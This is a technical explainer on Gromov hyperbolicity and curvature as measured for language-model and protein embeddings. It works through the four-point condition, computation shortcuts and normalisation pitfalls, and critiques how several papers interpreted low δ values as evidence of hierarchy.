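# Estimating the curvature and Gromov hyperbolicity of language model embeddings

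## What do hyperbolicity and curvature measure, and why does a tree score zero?

Gromov hyperbolicity, written δ, measures how much a set of distances differs from the distances between points of a tree. It is zero when the distances fit a tree exactly and grows as the fit gets worse. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in the 1980s to study infinite groups, and network researchers later applied it to graphs such as the internet. Researchers now also compute it for the vectors inside language models. Several have found low values and interpreted them as a sign that the models represent words or concepts in a hierarchy.

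A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a fixed list of numbers, or vector, called the token embedding. Each layer then computes a new vector for the token in its context, called the hidden state. Both kinds of vector are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where distance is usually the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) one. A set of n tokens has n(n−1)/2 pairwise distances, and Gromov hyperbolicity, δ, is computed from these distances alone.

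We look for a tree in the distances between embeddings because language contains many tree-like structures. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) points to lexical taxonomies, entailment relations, syntactic trees and program blocks, all of which a model handles with Euclidean vectors. In a taxonomy, cats and dogs are mammals, trout and salmon are fish, and mammals and fish are vertebrates. The path from cat to dog goes up one level to mammals and back down, while the path from cat to trout goes up two levels to vertebrates and back down. If a model stored this taxonomy in its distances, they should resemble the path lengths in the tree.

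### Four points and three sums

A metric assigns a distance to every pair of points. The distance is never negative, it is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). In a tree metric, the distances must also equal path lengths between points of a tree with weighted edges. It takes at least four points to distinguish a tree metric from other metrics, because the triangle inequality guarantees that the distances among any three points fit a tree with three arms.

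Build a small tree. Attach cat and dog to one inner node by edges of length 1 and 2, attach trout and salmon to another inner node by edges of length 1 and 3, and join the two inner nodes by a branch of length 4. There are three ways to split the four animals into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances:

- cat–dog plus trout–salmon: 3 + 4 = 7
- cat–trout plus dog–salmon: 6 + 9 = 15
- cat–salmon plus dog–trout: 8 + 7 = 15

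The two largest sums are equal whatever the five edge lengths are. Every sum includes each of the four outer edges once, which contributes 7. The pairing of cat with dog never crosses the inner branch, but the other two pairings each cross it twice, which adds 8 to both of their sums.

This is the four-point condition. For every four points x, y, z and w, under every labelling,

$$d(x,y)+d(z,w)\le\max\{d(x,z)+d(y,w),\; d(x,w)+d(y,z)\}.$$

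No sum may exceed both of the others, so the two largest must be equal. *Metric Testing* (2026) notes that if two of the four points may coincide, the triangle inequality follows as a special case.

Trees satisfy the condition. Peter Buneman proved the more useful converse in 1974. If every quadruple in a finite metric space satisfies the condition, a tree with exactly those distances exists. Checking the quadruples is therefore enough to establish that a tree exists, without drawing it. *A characterization of minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* (2015) adds that this tree is unique. *On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* (2015) notes that the tree may need inner nodes that are not data points. In the example, the table contains four animals, and the node where cat and dog meet is not one of them. A reader may call that node "mammal", but the distances don't supply a name for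 it.

Real distances never tie exactly, so one measures the gap. Call the three sums S ≤ M ≤ L. The four-point δ of the quadruple is

$$\delta=\frac{L-M}{2}.$$

The largest value over all quadruples is the maximum δ, Gromov's constant, and the average over quadruples is the mean δ.

The distances between the corners of a square with side 1 can't occur in a tree. Two of the pairings use opposite sides and give 1 + 1 = 2 each, while the third uses the diagonals and gives 2√2 ≈ 2.83, so δ = (2√2 − 2)/2 = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. In a tree, the diagonals could be this long only if they shared a branch, and one of the other pairings would have to cross that branch too, so its sum would be just as large. The square's diagonals are longer than its sides without any shared branch. The relative hyperbolicity, δ_rel, is 2δ divided by the diameter, the largest distance in the set. Here the diameter is √2, so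 δ_rel ≈ 0.828/1.414 ≈ 0.586.

Many papers and programs use an equivalent form that starts from a base point w. The Gromov product of x and y at w is

$$(x,y)_w=\tfrac12\left[d(x,w)+d(y,w)-d(x,y)\right].$$

In a tree this is the length of path that the routes from w to x and from w to y have in common before they part. With cat as the base point, dog and trout have the product 1, dog and salmon also 1, and trout and salmon 5, since those last two routes run together over cat's own edge and the inner branch. Gromov's condition is that

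$$(x,y)_w\ge\min\{(x,z)_w,\,(z,y)_w\}-\delta .$$

Each product equals half the total distance from w to the other three points, minus half of one of the three sums. The largest sum therefore gives the smallest product, and the gap between the two smallest products is (L − M)/2. On the square, with one corner as the base point, the products are 0.293, 0.707 and 0.707, and the gap is again 0.414.

### Where negative curvature comes in

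Nothing so far involves curvature. The connection is that negatively curved spaces, seen from far enough away, have nearly the distances of a tree.

Area grows much faster with radius in hyperbolic space than in flat space. A disc of radius r has area πr² in the flat plane and 2π(cosh r − 1) in the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, which for large r grows like πeʳ. At radius 1 the two areas are close (3.1 and 3.4), but at radius 10 they are 314 and about 69,000. A tree in which every node has two children needs this exponential growth in space, because it has 1,024 nodes at depth ten and over a million at depth twenty. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) relies on this argument to place the family tree of the world's languages in hyperbolic space, where the number of descendants can grow exponentially with depth below a protolanguage. That work starts from a known tree and picks a space to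 suit it. With language models, an unseen tree is inferred from distances, which is much less safe.

Triangles link hyperbolicity to curvature more exactly. When three points are joined by shortest paths, we can measure the greatest distance from a point on one side to the nearest point on the other two. In a tree this distance is zero, because the triangle collapses into three arms, each shared by two sides. In the flat plane it grows with the triangle, and for an equilateral triangle of side s it is 0.433s, measured from the middle of a side. In the hyperbolic plane it never exceeds 0.881, however large the triangle, a bound that *Hyperbolic geometry* (2020) derives as arsinh(1). *On the Hyperbolicity of Large-Scale Networks* (Kennedy, Narayan and Saniee, 2018) restates the general result that such a bound exists for any simply connected manifold whose curvature stays below some negative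 number, but not for Euclidean space.

The literature uses the letter δ for both this triangle constant and the four-point one. They are different numbers, but in spaces where shortest paths exist, each bounds the other. A four-point constant of δ guarantees a triangle constant of at most 3δ, and a triangle constant of δ guarantees a four-point constant of at most 2δ (Gilbert and Yim, 2024, *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*). For the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the smallest four-point constant is ln 2, about 0.693, as first proved in *Strong hyperbolicity* (Nica and Špakula, 2014). The four-point version is the practical one for embeddings, since a set of vectors comes with distances but without paths between them.

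The constant ln 2 is for the standard hyperbolic plane, which has curvature −1. A hyperbolic plane of curvature K = −1/k² is the standard plane with all distances multiplied by k, so its constant is k ln 2, or ln 2/√|K|. Curvature −4 gives 0.35 and curvature −0.01 gives 6.9. Stronger negative curvature means a smaller δ, and a tree, with δ = 0, is the limiting case as the curvature goes to minus infinity. The Euclidean plane has no finite constant, because a square of side s has δ ≈ 0.414s and s can be arbitrarily large.

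### Why only a value relative to size means anything

The hyperbolic plane has a finite δ and the flat plane does not, but every finite set of points has a finite δ because the triangle inequality limits it to at most half the diameter. For data, then, a finite δ can't distinguish a tree from a grid or a set of random points. *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (Quraishi, 2026) gives the example of a square grid whose points have whole-number coordinates from 0 to n, with distances counted along the grid lines. Its δ is n, which reflects only the size of the grid. δ also depends on the units, since multiplying every embedding by ten multiplies δ by ten but leaves the arrangement unchanged.

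Dividing by the diameter removes both problems. With the factor 2, δ_rel ranges from 0 for a tree to a maximum of 1, which the grid reaches. For Euclidean distances between vectors, the maximum is lower. Quraishi proves that the largest possible ratio of δ to the diameter in the hyperbolic plane is (√2 − 1)/√2, or about 0.293, and earlier work had shown the same limit for the flat plane. The square reaches this limit, which gives it a δ_rel of about 0.586.

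The limit holds in any number of dimensions, so it applies to vectors with thousands of coordinates. Let p and q be the two distances that make up the largest sum L. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds in every Euclidean space, bounds the product pq by the sum of two products, one for each of the other pairings. Each of those products is at most M²/4, so M is at least √(2pq). The triangle inequality also gives M ≥ (p + q)/2. Together, these bounds imply that L − M is at most 0.586 times the larger of p and q. For Euclidean distances, the maximum δ_rel is therefore 0.586, and a δ_rel of 0.3 is about half of that.

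Quraishi also derives an exact formula for the largest δ that four points of a given diameter x can have in the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1:

$$\Gamma(x)=x-\cosh^{-1}\!\left(\cosh^2\frac{x}{2}\right).$$

Putting in a few values shows how much the score depends on the extent of the data:

| Diameter | Largest δ, hyperbolic plane | As δ_rel | Largest δ, flat plane | As δ_rel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
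| 1 | 0.279 | 0.558 | 0.293 | 0.586 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.272 | 1.464 | 0.586 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.139 | 2.929 | 0.586 |
| 20 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 5.858 | 0.586 |

Points in a small patch of the hyperbolic plane have almost the same δ_rel as points in the flat plane. This value falls only when the points spread over distances much larger than the scale set by the curvature.

The theory gives no threshold for how low δ must be before a single finite set counts as hyperbolic. *Negatively Curved Graphs* (2015) asks when a finite graph "deserves the label" hyperbolic. Kennedy and his co-authors note that for a family of growing graphs, one can ask whether δ divided by the diameter tends to zero. A language model's vocabulary, however, is a single fixed set. For a single network, they plot the thickness of triangles against their size. The curve flattens for AT&T's internet network, where no triangle is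 thicker than 3 and the network diameter is 12, but keeps rising in a straight line for a flat triangular lattice. A single δ_rel does not show how thickness changes with triangle size.

### Tree fit, negative curvature and hierarchy

A low δ_rel is direct evidence only that the distances nearly fit a tree. Papers on embeddings tend to conclude from it that the space is also negatively curved and that the model encodes a conceptual hierarchy. *Manify* (Chlenski, Du and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for curved spaces, introduces δ as a notion of "global negative curvature" and in the next sentence as deviation from an idealised tree. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) treats thin triangles, negative curvature and tree-likeness together when it assesses embeddings. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the token embeddings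 of a GPT model are highly hyperbolic, with frequent tokens near the origin and rare ones farther out, "indicating a latent tree structure". *HELM* (2025), which proposes language models built in hyperbolic space, infers hyperbolicity from negative values of a local curvature measure, and a hierarchy among tokens from their skewed frequencies.

Curvature bounded above by a negative number implies a finite δ, but a finite δ does not imply negative curvature. Points on a straight line in flat space have δ = 0, because a line is a tree without branches. Four points on a sphere at the corners of a regular tetrahedron are all equally far apart along the surface, so their three sums of distances are equal and δ is again 0, even though the sphere has positive curvature. Conversely, the table above shows that small patches of a negatively curved plane score like flat ones. A low mean δ does not even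 guarantee thin triangles, since Gilbert and Yim constructed graphs on which the mean δ shrinks towards zero while the average triangle keeps getting fatter.

A simpler example shows that δ = 0 does not imply a conceptual hierarchy. In a star tree, every data point is joined to a single centre by its own arm. For any four points with arms of length a, b, c and e, all three sums equal a + b + c + e, so δ = 0. Conversely, *Buneman's theorem for trees with exatcly n vertices* (2014) observes that when the three sums of a quadruple in a tree are equal, the part of the tree that joins the four points must be a star. Data on a star fit a tree perfectly, but no two tokens share a branch that excludes the others, so the tree has no node for a group such as mammals or fish.

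Any set of equidistant points has δ = 0, because its distances match those between the tips of a star whose arms all have the same length. A clique, a graph in which every node is a neighbour of every other, therefore also has δ = 0. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) states that the graphs with δ = 0 are exactly those made of cliques joined in a tree-like way. For a language model, the corresponding case is a vocabulary in which each token has its own coordinate axis. Every pair of tokens is then √2 apart, so δ_rel is exactly 0 even though the embedding contains no information about which tokens are related. Random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly equidistant. A star with arms of unequal length still has δ = 0, so one with short arms for frequent tokens and long arms for rare ones would match the picture in the survey, including its tree structure,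 without any nesting.

Even when a tree has real branches, it can be the wrong tree, and δ can't detect this because the formula doesn't use the labels. In the four-animal example, swapping the labels dog and trout puts cat with trout and dog with salmon. The taxonomy is now wrong, but the table holds the same six numbers in different places, so δ is still 0.

At least in these examples, the smallest sum, S, reflects how the points are grouped. In the animal tree, S is 7 and the other two sums are 15, and the difference is twice the length of the inner branch that separates mammals from fish. A star has no inner branch, and S equals M and L. The formula for δ uses only L and M, so δ does not measure this difference.

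## How is the number computed, and which choices change it?

The exact maximum δ comes from the quadruple with the widest gap between its two largest sums. The obvious way to find it is to check every quadruple, but a set of n points has n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 of them, so the work grows with the fourth power of n. There are about 41 billion quadruples for 1,000 points and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Published scores for neural networks therefore use shortcuts, and the most common one can halve the result.

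### One base point and one matrix

This shortcut fixes one point w and checks only the quadruples that contain it. With 1,000 points, 166 million quadruples remain, or 0.4% of the total. Fournier, Ismail and Vigneron (2012), in *Computing the Gromov hyperbolicity of a discrete metric space*, observed that the check amounts to a kind of matrix product. Let A be the matrix of Gromov products at w, so that its entry in row i and column j is the product of points i and j, and define

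$$(A\otimes A)_{ij}=\max_k\,\min\{A_{ik},A_{kj}\}.$$

The matrix product $A\otimes A$ takes the smaller entry of each pair and keeps the largest result, where ordinary matrix multiplication would multiply the pairs and add the results. In a tree, the Gromov product $A_{ij}$ of points $i$ and $j$ is never below the smaller of $A_{ik}$ and $A_{kj}$ for any third point $k$, so $(A\otimes A)_{ij}$ is the least value that a tree would allow for $A_{ij}$. The largest entry of $(A\otimes A) - A$ is the furthest that any $A_{ij}$ falls below this bound, and it equals $\delta_w$, the value of $\delta$ at the base point $w$.

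The example is again the square with side 1, with one corner as the base. The rows and columns stand for the other three corners in order: a neighbour of the base, the opposite corner, and the other neighbour.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.707&0.293\\0.707&1.414&0.707\\0.293&0.707&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two neighbours have a Gromov product of 0.293. Each has a product of 0.707 with the opposite corner, so in a tree the neighbours' product would be at least 0.707. The shortfall is 0.414. Every other entry of the difference is zero, so the result is 0.414, which agrees with the four-point formula.

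For n points, a plain implementation takes about n³ steps to compute δ from one base point, as in the library of Chlenski and colleagues. Fournier and colleagues reduce this to about n^2.69 steps with a fast algorithm for the max-min product. Repeating the calculation for every base point gives the exact maximum δ in about n^3.69 steps. Their faster, approximate method builds a tree in n² steps and uses the tree's largest error as the estimate. That estimate is never too low, but it can be too high by a factor of 2 log₂ n, or about 20 for 1,000 points, so it has little use on a scale from 0 to 1.

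Using a single base point gives a better guarantee, but it only places the true value between δ_w and 2δ_w. Five points, the four corners of the square and its centre, are enough to produce both ends of this range. With a corner as the base, δ_w is 0.414, which is the true value. The centre is 0.707 from each corner, and together with any three corners it gives the sums 2.121, 1.707 and 1.707, so with the centre as the base, δ_w is 0.207. This is exactly half the true value because the worst quadruple consists of the four corners and doesn't include the centre.

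Another shortcut is to draw quadruples at random. This gives an unbiased estimate of the mean δ, but the maximum over a sample can never exceed the true maximum and usually falls below it. Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity*, draw K small batches of m points and use every quadruple within each batch, which takes on the order of K·m⁴ steps however large the full set is. They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation so that they can optimise it by gradient descent. They note that the method can fail on a large tree with four extra points attached far away, because those four points may determine δ and small random batches will rarely contain all of them.

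Houedry and colleagues prove that their estimate comes close to the true value when the distances are independent random numbers. Distances between vectors don't meet this condition, because two points that lie close together have similar distances to everything else. The paper does report good agreement on a variety of graphs, so the method may work better than the theorem guarantees.

### The protocol that later papers copy

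The standard recipe for neural embeddings comes from computer vision. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, wanted to know whether image data would suit hyperbolic space. Their procedure, published at a vision conference in 2020, has five steps:

1. Pass the images through a pretrained network and keep the feature vectors.
2. Draw 1,000 vectors at random and compute their Euclidean distances.
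3. Fix one base point and compute δ_w with the max-min product.
4. Multiply by 2 and divide by the diameter of the sample.
5. Repeat for 10 samples and report the average.

They got δ_rel values from 0.17 to 0.26 for three networks and four image collections, with standard deviations of at most 0.02. They concluded that image data are highly hyperbolic, since the values are much closer to 0 than to 1.

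Step 3 contains an error, because δ generally depends on the base point w, as the five points above show. Khrulkov and colleagues justify using a single base point by stating that δ "is independent of w", but this is true of a perfect tree, where δ is zero from every base point, and not in general. With a single base point, a reported 0.26 means that the sample's maximum δ_rel is between 0.26 and 0.52. The small standard deviations don't rule out a higher maximum, because ten samples with ordinary base points can all underestimate it by a similar amount.

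Many later papers use the recipe with few changes. *Hyperbolic VAE via Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2022) keeps the 1,000 images and 10 repeats and draws the base point at random. *Hyperbolic Vision Transformers* (2022) applies the same matrix procedure to newer image encoders, and *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2023) extends it from the final features to the intermediate layers. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) adopts the normalisation and the stated range of 0 to 1.

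Yang, B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, apply the same recipe to the token embeddings of language models, again with Euclidean distance. They compute δ_rel for each prompt, using its tokens as the set of points, and average over the prompts in a data set. *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* (2025) uses the score with T5, a model that encodes a text and then generates an answer, and converts the score into a curvature for the embedding space.

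Chlenski and colleagues repeated six of the original image measurements with their own code and got 0.21 to 0.27, all within 0.03 of the published numbers, so the method is reproducible. But their code also fixes one base point, so we can't tell from the agreement what is missed by using only one.

### The scale for Euclidean distances ends at 0.586

δ_rel can't exceed 0.586 for straight-line distances, as derived earlier, so it can't come near 1. The derivation used two lower bounds on the middle sum M, √(2pq) and (p + q)/2, where p is the longer and q the shorter of the two distances in the largest sum. The first bound keeps L − M at or below 0.586p when q is at least 0.172p, and the second does so when q is smaller. Khrulkov and colleagues nevertheless interpret their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean "complete non-hyperbolicity", and Yang and colleagues describe values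 near 1 as the sign of a flat structure.

The image scores of 0.17 to 0.26 are 29% to 44% of the highest possible value. If using a single base point gave only half of the true δ, the upper end of that range would be 89%. A value that high would not fit the original interpretation of the scores as "significantly closer to 0 than to 1".

Khrulkov and colleagues report a reference value of 0.97 for points on an ordinary sphere, and Yang and colleagues report 0.99 for their "sphere space". Both exceed the upper limit for straight-line distances, but distances along the surface would explain them. For four points equally spaced around the equator, neighbours are 90° apart and opposite points 180°, so the three sums are 180°, 180° and 360°, and δ_rel is (360 − 180)/180 = 1. With straight-line distances, the same points form a square and δ_rel is 0.586. Comparing Euclidean scores for embeddings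 with a surface-distance score for a sphere therefore makes the embeddings look more tree-like than using the same distance for both would.

### Other distances, other scores

Cosine distance is a common alternative for language models because it depends only on the directions of the vectors. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, this is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the two give the same δ_rel. On the four equator points, cosine distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposite points, and δ_rel is again 1. With this distance δ_rel can't exceed 1, because the squared diagonals of any quadrilateral add up to no more than its squared sides.

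Squaring the distances can also give a positive score to points that would otherwise score 0. Four points on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 have δ = 0 with ordinary distances. Their squared distances have the sums 2, 8 and 10, which gives δ_rel = 2/9, about 0.22. Squared distances also break the triangle inequality. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The theorems that connect δ to trees assume a metric, so they don't apply to squared distances. Using the angle as the distance avoids this problem because angles satisfy the triangle inequality, but the maximum score is then 1 and the result isn't comparable with a Euclidean score.

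A score of 0.25 can't be interpreted without knowing which distance was used. It is 43% of the maximum for straight-line distances and 25% of the maximum for angles or cosine distance. Even these percentages aren't fully comparable, because they adjust only for the different maximums, and changing the distance also changes which quadruples have the largest gap.

### Maximum or mean, δ or 2δ

Reporting the maximum four-point δ instead of the mean changed the result by a factor of about eight in one study. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave the same 10,000 prompts to 32 language models and turned every response into a vector. They treated each model as a point and measured the distance between two models as the average Euclidean distance between their responses to the same prompt. The mean δ divided by the diameter was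 0.015, and the maximum was 0.125.

Qiao and colleagues also tried a distance that compares how the individual token vectors of two responses are distributed. The mean is again 0.015, and the maximum is 0.155. This distance averages squared quantities and may violate the triangle inequality, so they call its score a descriptive diagnostic.

None of these numbers includes the factor 2. On the δ_rel scale the means become 0.03 and the maxima 0.25 and 0.31. A reader who put the published mean of 0.015 beside the 0.25 that Khrulkov and colleagues report for image features would think the language models were 17 times closer to a tree. The matching statistic is the maximum, and with the factor 2 it is also 0.25. (Even that comparison is rough, since one set has 32 points and the other 1,000.)

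Qiao and colleagues interpret the gap between mean and maximum as local departures from a geometry that is tree-like on average. That's a fair description, but the departures can be large. The diameter is 111.8, so the worst quadruple has a δ of about 14, about twice the distance between the two most similar models (6.8).

The choice between the maximum and mean δ also matters because only the maximum comes with a guarantee of how well a tree can fit the data. Houedry and colleagues cite a result by Gromov that any n points can be placed in a tree that lengthens no distance and shortens none by more than 2δ log₂(n − 2), where δ is the maximum. Divided by the diameter, this error bound is δ_rel times log₂(n − 2). For 1,000 points the logarithm is about 10, so a δ_rel of 0.25 allows errors of up to 2.5 diameters, which is more than any distance in the data. At that sample size, the bound is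 informative only when δ_rel is below about 0.1. The best tree may fit far better than the bound, but checking this requires building the tree and measuring its error.

### What happens without any normalisation

Chourasia, Ali and Patterson (2025), in *Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining*, report the average δ over random quadruples of protein embeddings in raw units, without dividing it by anything. They compute it once with Euclidean distance and once with the distance of the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. The embeddings come from four models that are trained on protein sequences and treat amino acids much as a language model treats words. One of the data sets, PDB186, has 186 proteins, half of which bind to DNA.

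Of the four models, ProtT5 has either the most tree-like embeddings or the least, depending on the distance used. With Euclidean distance, it has the lowest mean δ, 0.042, against 1.62 for SeqVec. Chourasia and colleagues take this as a sign that ProtT5 has a tree-like structure and SeqVec deviates from one. With Poincaré distance, ProtT5 has the highest value, 0.045, and TAPE has the lowest, 0.003.

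Most of this reversal is a matter of scale, and one can check that from their own results. They don't give a diameter, but they do report a second score based on neighbour joining, an algorithm that builds a tree by repeatedly joining pairs of points. For each pair it computes

$$Q(i,j)=(n-2)\,d(i,j)-\sum_k d(i,k)-\sum_k d(j,k).$$

Chourasia and colleagues average the absolute values of Q and treat a low average as evidence of a tree. But the triangle inequality makes every Q negative, so the average absolute value is exactly n times the mean distance, whatever the shape of the data. Dividing this average by 186 gives the missing scale, a mean distance of 39.1 for SeqVec and 1.7 for ProtT5 in the Euclidean case. The table shows the reported values for PDB186 before and after division by the mean distance.

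| Model | Mean δ, Euclidean | Divided by mean distance | Mean δ, Poincaré | Divided by mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqVec | 1.623 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| ESM-2 | 0.873 | 0.176 | 0.018 | 0.176 |
| TAPE | 0.418 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| ProtT5 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.015 |

After rescaling, the four models rank in the same order under both distances. ProtT5 still has the lowest δ, but under Euclidean distance SeqVec's δ is now only 1.7 times as high, down from 39 times. Chourasia and colleagues also link low δ to accuracy in predicting which proteins bind to DNA. In their discussion, they rank ESM-2 second of the four models at this task, but it has by far the highest rescaled δ.

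On the other two data sets, collections of 901 and 949 short peptides tested against cancer cells, the same calculation ranks the models differently. SeqVec now has the lowest rescaled score, between 0.018 and 0.020 under either distance, and ProtT5's is about twice as high. Each model's Euclidean and Poincaré scores are nearly equal on these data sets. For three of the four models, this is because their mean Poincaré distances are below 0.14. Hyperbolic space is almost flat at that size, and near the centre of the ball the Poincaré distance is twice the straight-line distance. Using the Poincaré distance adds no tree structure to the embeddings.

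There is a more basic problem with these values. Gromov's condition, which Chourasia and colleagues state correctly, requires δ to be at least

$$\min\{(a,b)_w,(b,c)_w\}-(a,c)_w .$$

Their Algorithm 1 computes this difference with the opposite sign, by subtracting the minimum from the product of a and c. This changes the result because each quadruple has three Gromov products at w, and random sampling decides which one is used as (a,c). The printed formula therefore returns −δ, δ or (L − S)/2, where S and L are the smallest and largest of the three sums. The first two cancel on average, so the mean is (L − S)/6 rather than δ.

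The difference between L and S reflects grouping. In the four-animal tree, this difference is 8, while δ is 0. The printed algorithm gives an average of 1.33 and a maximum of 4 for that tree, and the maximum equals the length of the branch between mammals and fish. The algorithm gives 0 for a star tree. If the published values come from this algorithm, a low score means that the embeddings have little nested grouping relative to their scale, which is nearly the opposite of how Chourasia and colleagues read it.

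The code used in the paper may differ from the printed algorithm. One test case is a random graph in which 80% of all pairs are neighbours and almost all others are two steps apart. The correct mean δ for such a graph is about 0.28, and the printed formula gives about 0.13. The paper reports 0.31, which is closer to the correct value. Flipping the sign in the printed algorithm wouldn't correct the mean, because averaging over random labellings would then give −(L − S)/6. The program has to take the largest of the three possible values for each quadruple before it averages.

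Their test cases, none of which is a tree, could not have exposed the error. The sphere scored 0.32, the random graph 0.31 and the Poincaré disc 0.29, with standard deviations between 0.19 and 0.33, so the disc, the only one that should be hyperbolic, is barely distinguishable from the other two. Khrulkov and colleagues did test a tree, and their code returned 0.0, as correct code must for any tree, including one with long inner branches.

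## What values have been reported for language models, and how were they read?

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues found δ_rel values between 0.06 and 0.12 for the token embeddings of four language models, and concluded that the embeddings have a latent tree-like structure. They used these values to motivate HypLoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model and applies them in hyperbolic space.

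### Token embeddings: 0.06 to 0.12

The texts come from four collections of arithmetic word problems, MAWPS, SVAMP, GSM8K and AQuA, with 2,811 test problems in all. Yang and colleagues compute one δ_rel per problem and average over each collection. *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry*, an earlier workshop paper by Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024), reports the same values for token embeddings and adds values for the hidden states of the last layer. In the table, the first number in each cell is for token embeddings and the second is for last hidden states.

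| Model | MAWPS | SVAMP | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.08 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.08 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.30 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.11 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.31 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.06 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.08 / 0.26 |

The token scores are 10% to 20% of 0.586, the maximum for Euclidean distances. If the code fixes a single base point, as the standard method does, the true values could be up to twice as high, but they would still be at most 0.24, well below the maximum. The distances between token embeddings are therefore fairly close to distances in a tree.

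It's less clear that this tree has anything to do with meaning. Token embeddings ignore context, so the score depends only on which tokens a problem contains. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. A low value therefore can't reflect the syntax of a problem or the steps of its solution, only relations between its words. But a word problem usually contains few words from one taxonomy. One example in the workshop paper is to find the number of children in a city from its population and the number of adults. Thousands of such problems with different words have nearly the same score, with standard deviations of only 0.01 or 0.02. That looks more like a property of almost any small set of token embeddings than a result of how the particular words are related.

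Yang and colleagues compare their scores with five reference values:

- points on a sphere: 0.99
- a random graph: 0.62
- PubMed, a citation network of medical papers: 0.40
- a scale-free graph, in which a few nodes have very many neighbours: 0.00
- a tree: 0.00

None of these references is a set of random vectors of the same dimension as the embeddings, which would be the obvious comparison. Yang and colleagues also measure distances in the references along the surface of the sphere and along the edges of the graphs, so the sphere can score above the Euclidean maximum.

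The graph values are also hard to interpret. For each reference, Yang and colleagues draw 1,000 quadruples and take the maximum. The workshop paper gives 0.40 ± 0.04 for PubMed, and the later paper gives 0.40 ± 0.45 without explaining the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible standard deviation around a mean of 0.40 is 0.49, so a value of 0.45 would mean that nearly all the scores were close to either 0 or 1. The scale-free graph may have scored zero because it was a tree. A common way to generate scale-free graphs attaches each new node to existing ones, which creates no cycles if each new node gets only one edge.

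The workshop paper also gave a reference score of 0.14 for points in the Poincaré disc, which the later paper leaves out. This is the maximum that Quraishi's formula gives for a set of diameter 10. The token embeddings all score lower than this sample of actual hyperbolic space, but the sample's score depends mostly on how widely its points were spread.

Yang and colleagues tested whether Euclidean distances between embeddings can reveal the hyperbolicity of the underlying data. They embedded the reference structures with a two-layer graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node from the node and its neighbours up to two steps away. The δ of the embeddings rose with the δ of the originals, although the values didn't match. This gives the method some support, but they tested only five structures, and their network received each graph's edges as input, which a language model does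 not. Inferring tree-like data from a low δ also requires that only tree-like data produce a low δ, and the test can't show this without an example of unstructured data.

### Word frequency and distance from the origin

The second argument for a hierarchy uses the norm of each embedding, its distance from the origin. Yang and colleagues counted how often tokens occur in the word problems and compared four groups of words. The frequencies below are for LLaMA3-8B, and the other columns give the mean norm in each model.

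| Words | Mean frequency | Gemma-7B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to, in, have, that, and, is, for | 4,937 | 3.16 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.35 |
| how, much, many, time, cost | 2,710 | 3.56 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 0.46 |
| animal, fruit, number, color, size | 293 | 3.77 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| dog, apple, 380, purple, small and others | 97 | 4.00 | 1.36 | 1.50 | 0.57 |

In all four models, the norm increases from the most frequent group to the least frequent. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy with general terms near the centre and specific ones farther out.

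The trend is consistent, but most of it is a contrast between function words and nouns. "To" and "in" have the smallest norms, and neither is a more general term for "dog" or "apple" in any taxonomy. The relevant comparison is between category words such as "animal" and "fruit" and instances such as "dog" and "apple". In LLaMA-13B, the mean norms of these two groups differ by only 0.007, and their ranges almost coincide (1.453 to 1.532 for categories, 1.470 to 1.526 for instances). The gap is larger in Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, but the category words are also about three times as frequent there, so frequency alone could explain it. Comparing categories and instances of equal frequency would separate the effect of frequency from that of hierarchy.

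Norms also don't show which words share a branch, and a star tree could produce the same table. Finding a taxonomy would require checking whether "apple" and "banana" share a branch that excludes "dog", and neither paper reports such a check.

Yang and colleagues add a third argument, based on a power law. The number of tokens that occur k times in the word problems is roughly proportional to k^−1.9. On six collections of commonsense questions, the exponent lies between 1.76 and 1.94. They cite work on networks that links power laws to hierarchies and hyperbolic space. But the exponent comes from counting tokens in the texts, so replacing every embedding with a random vector would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't be evidence about the geometry of the model.

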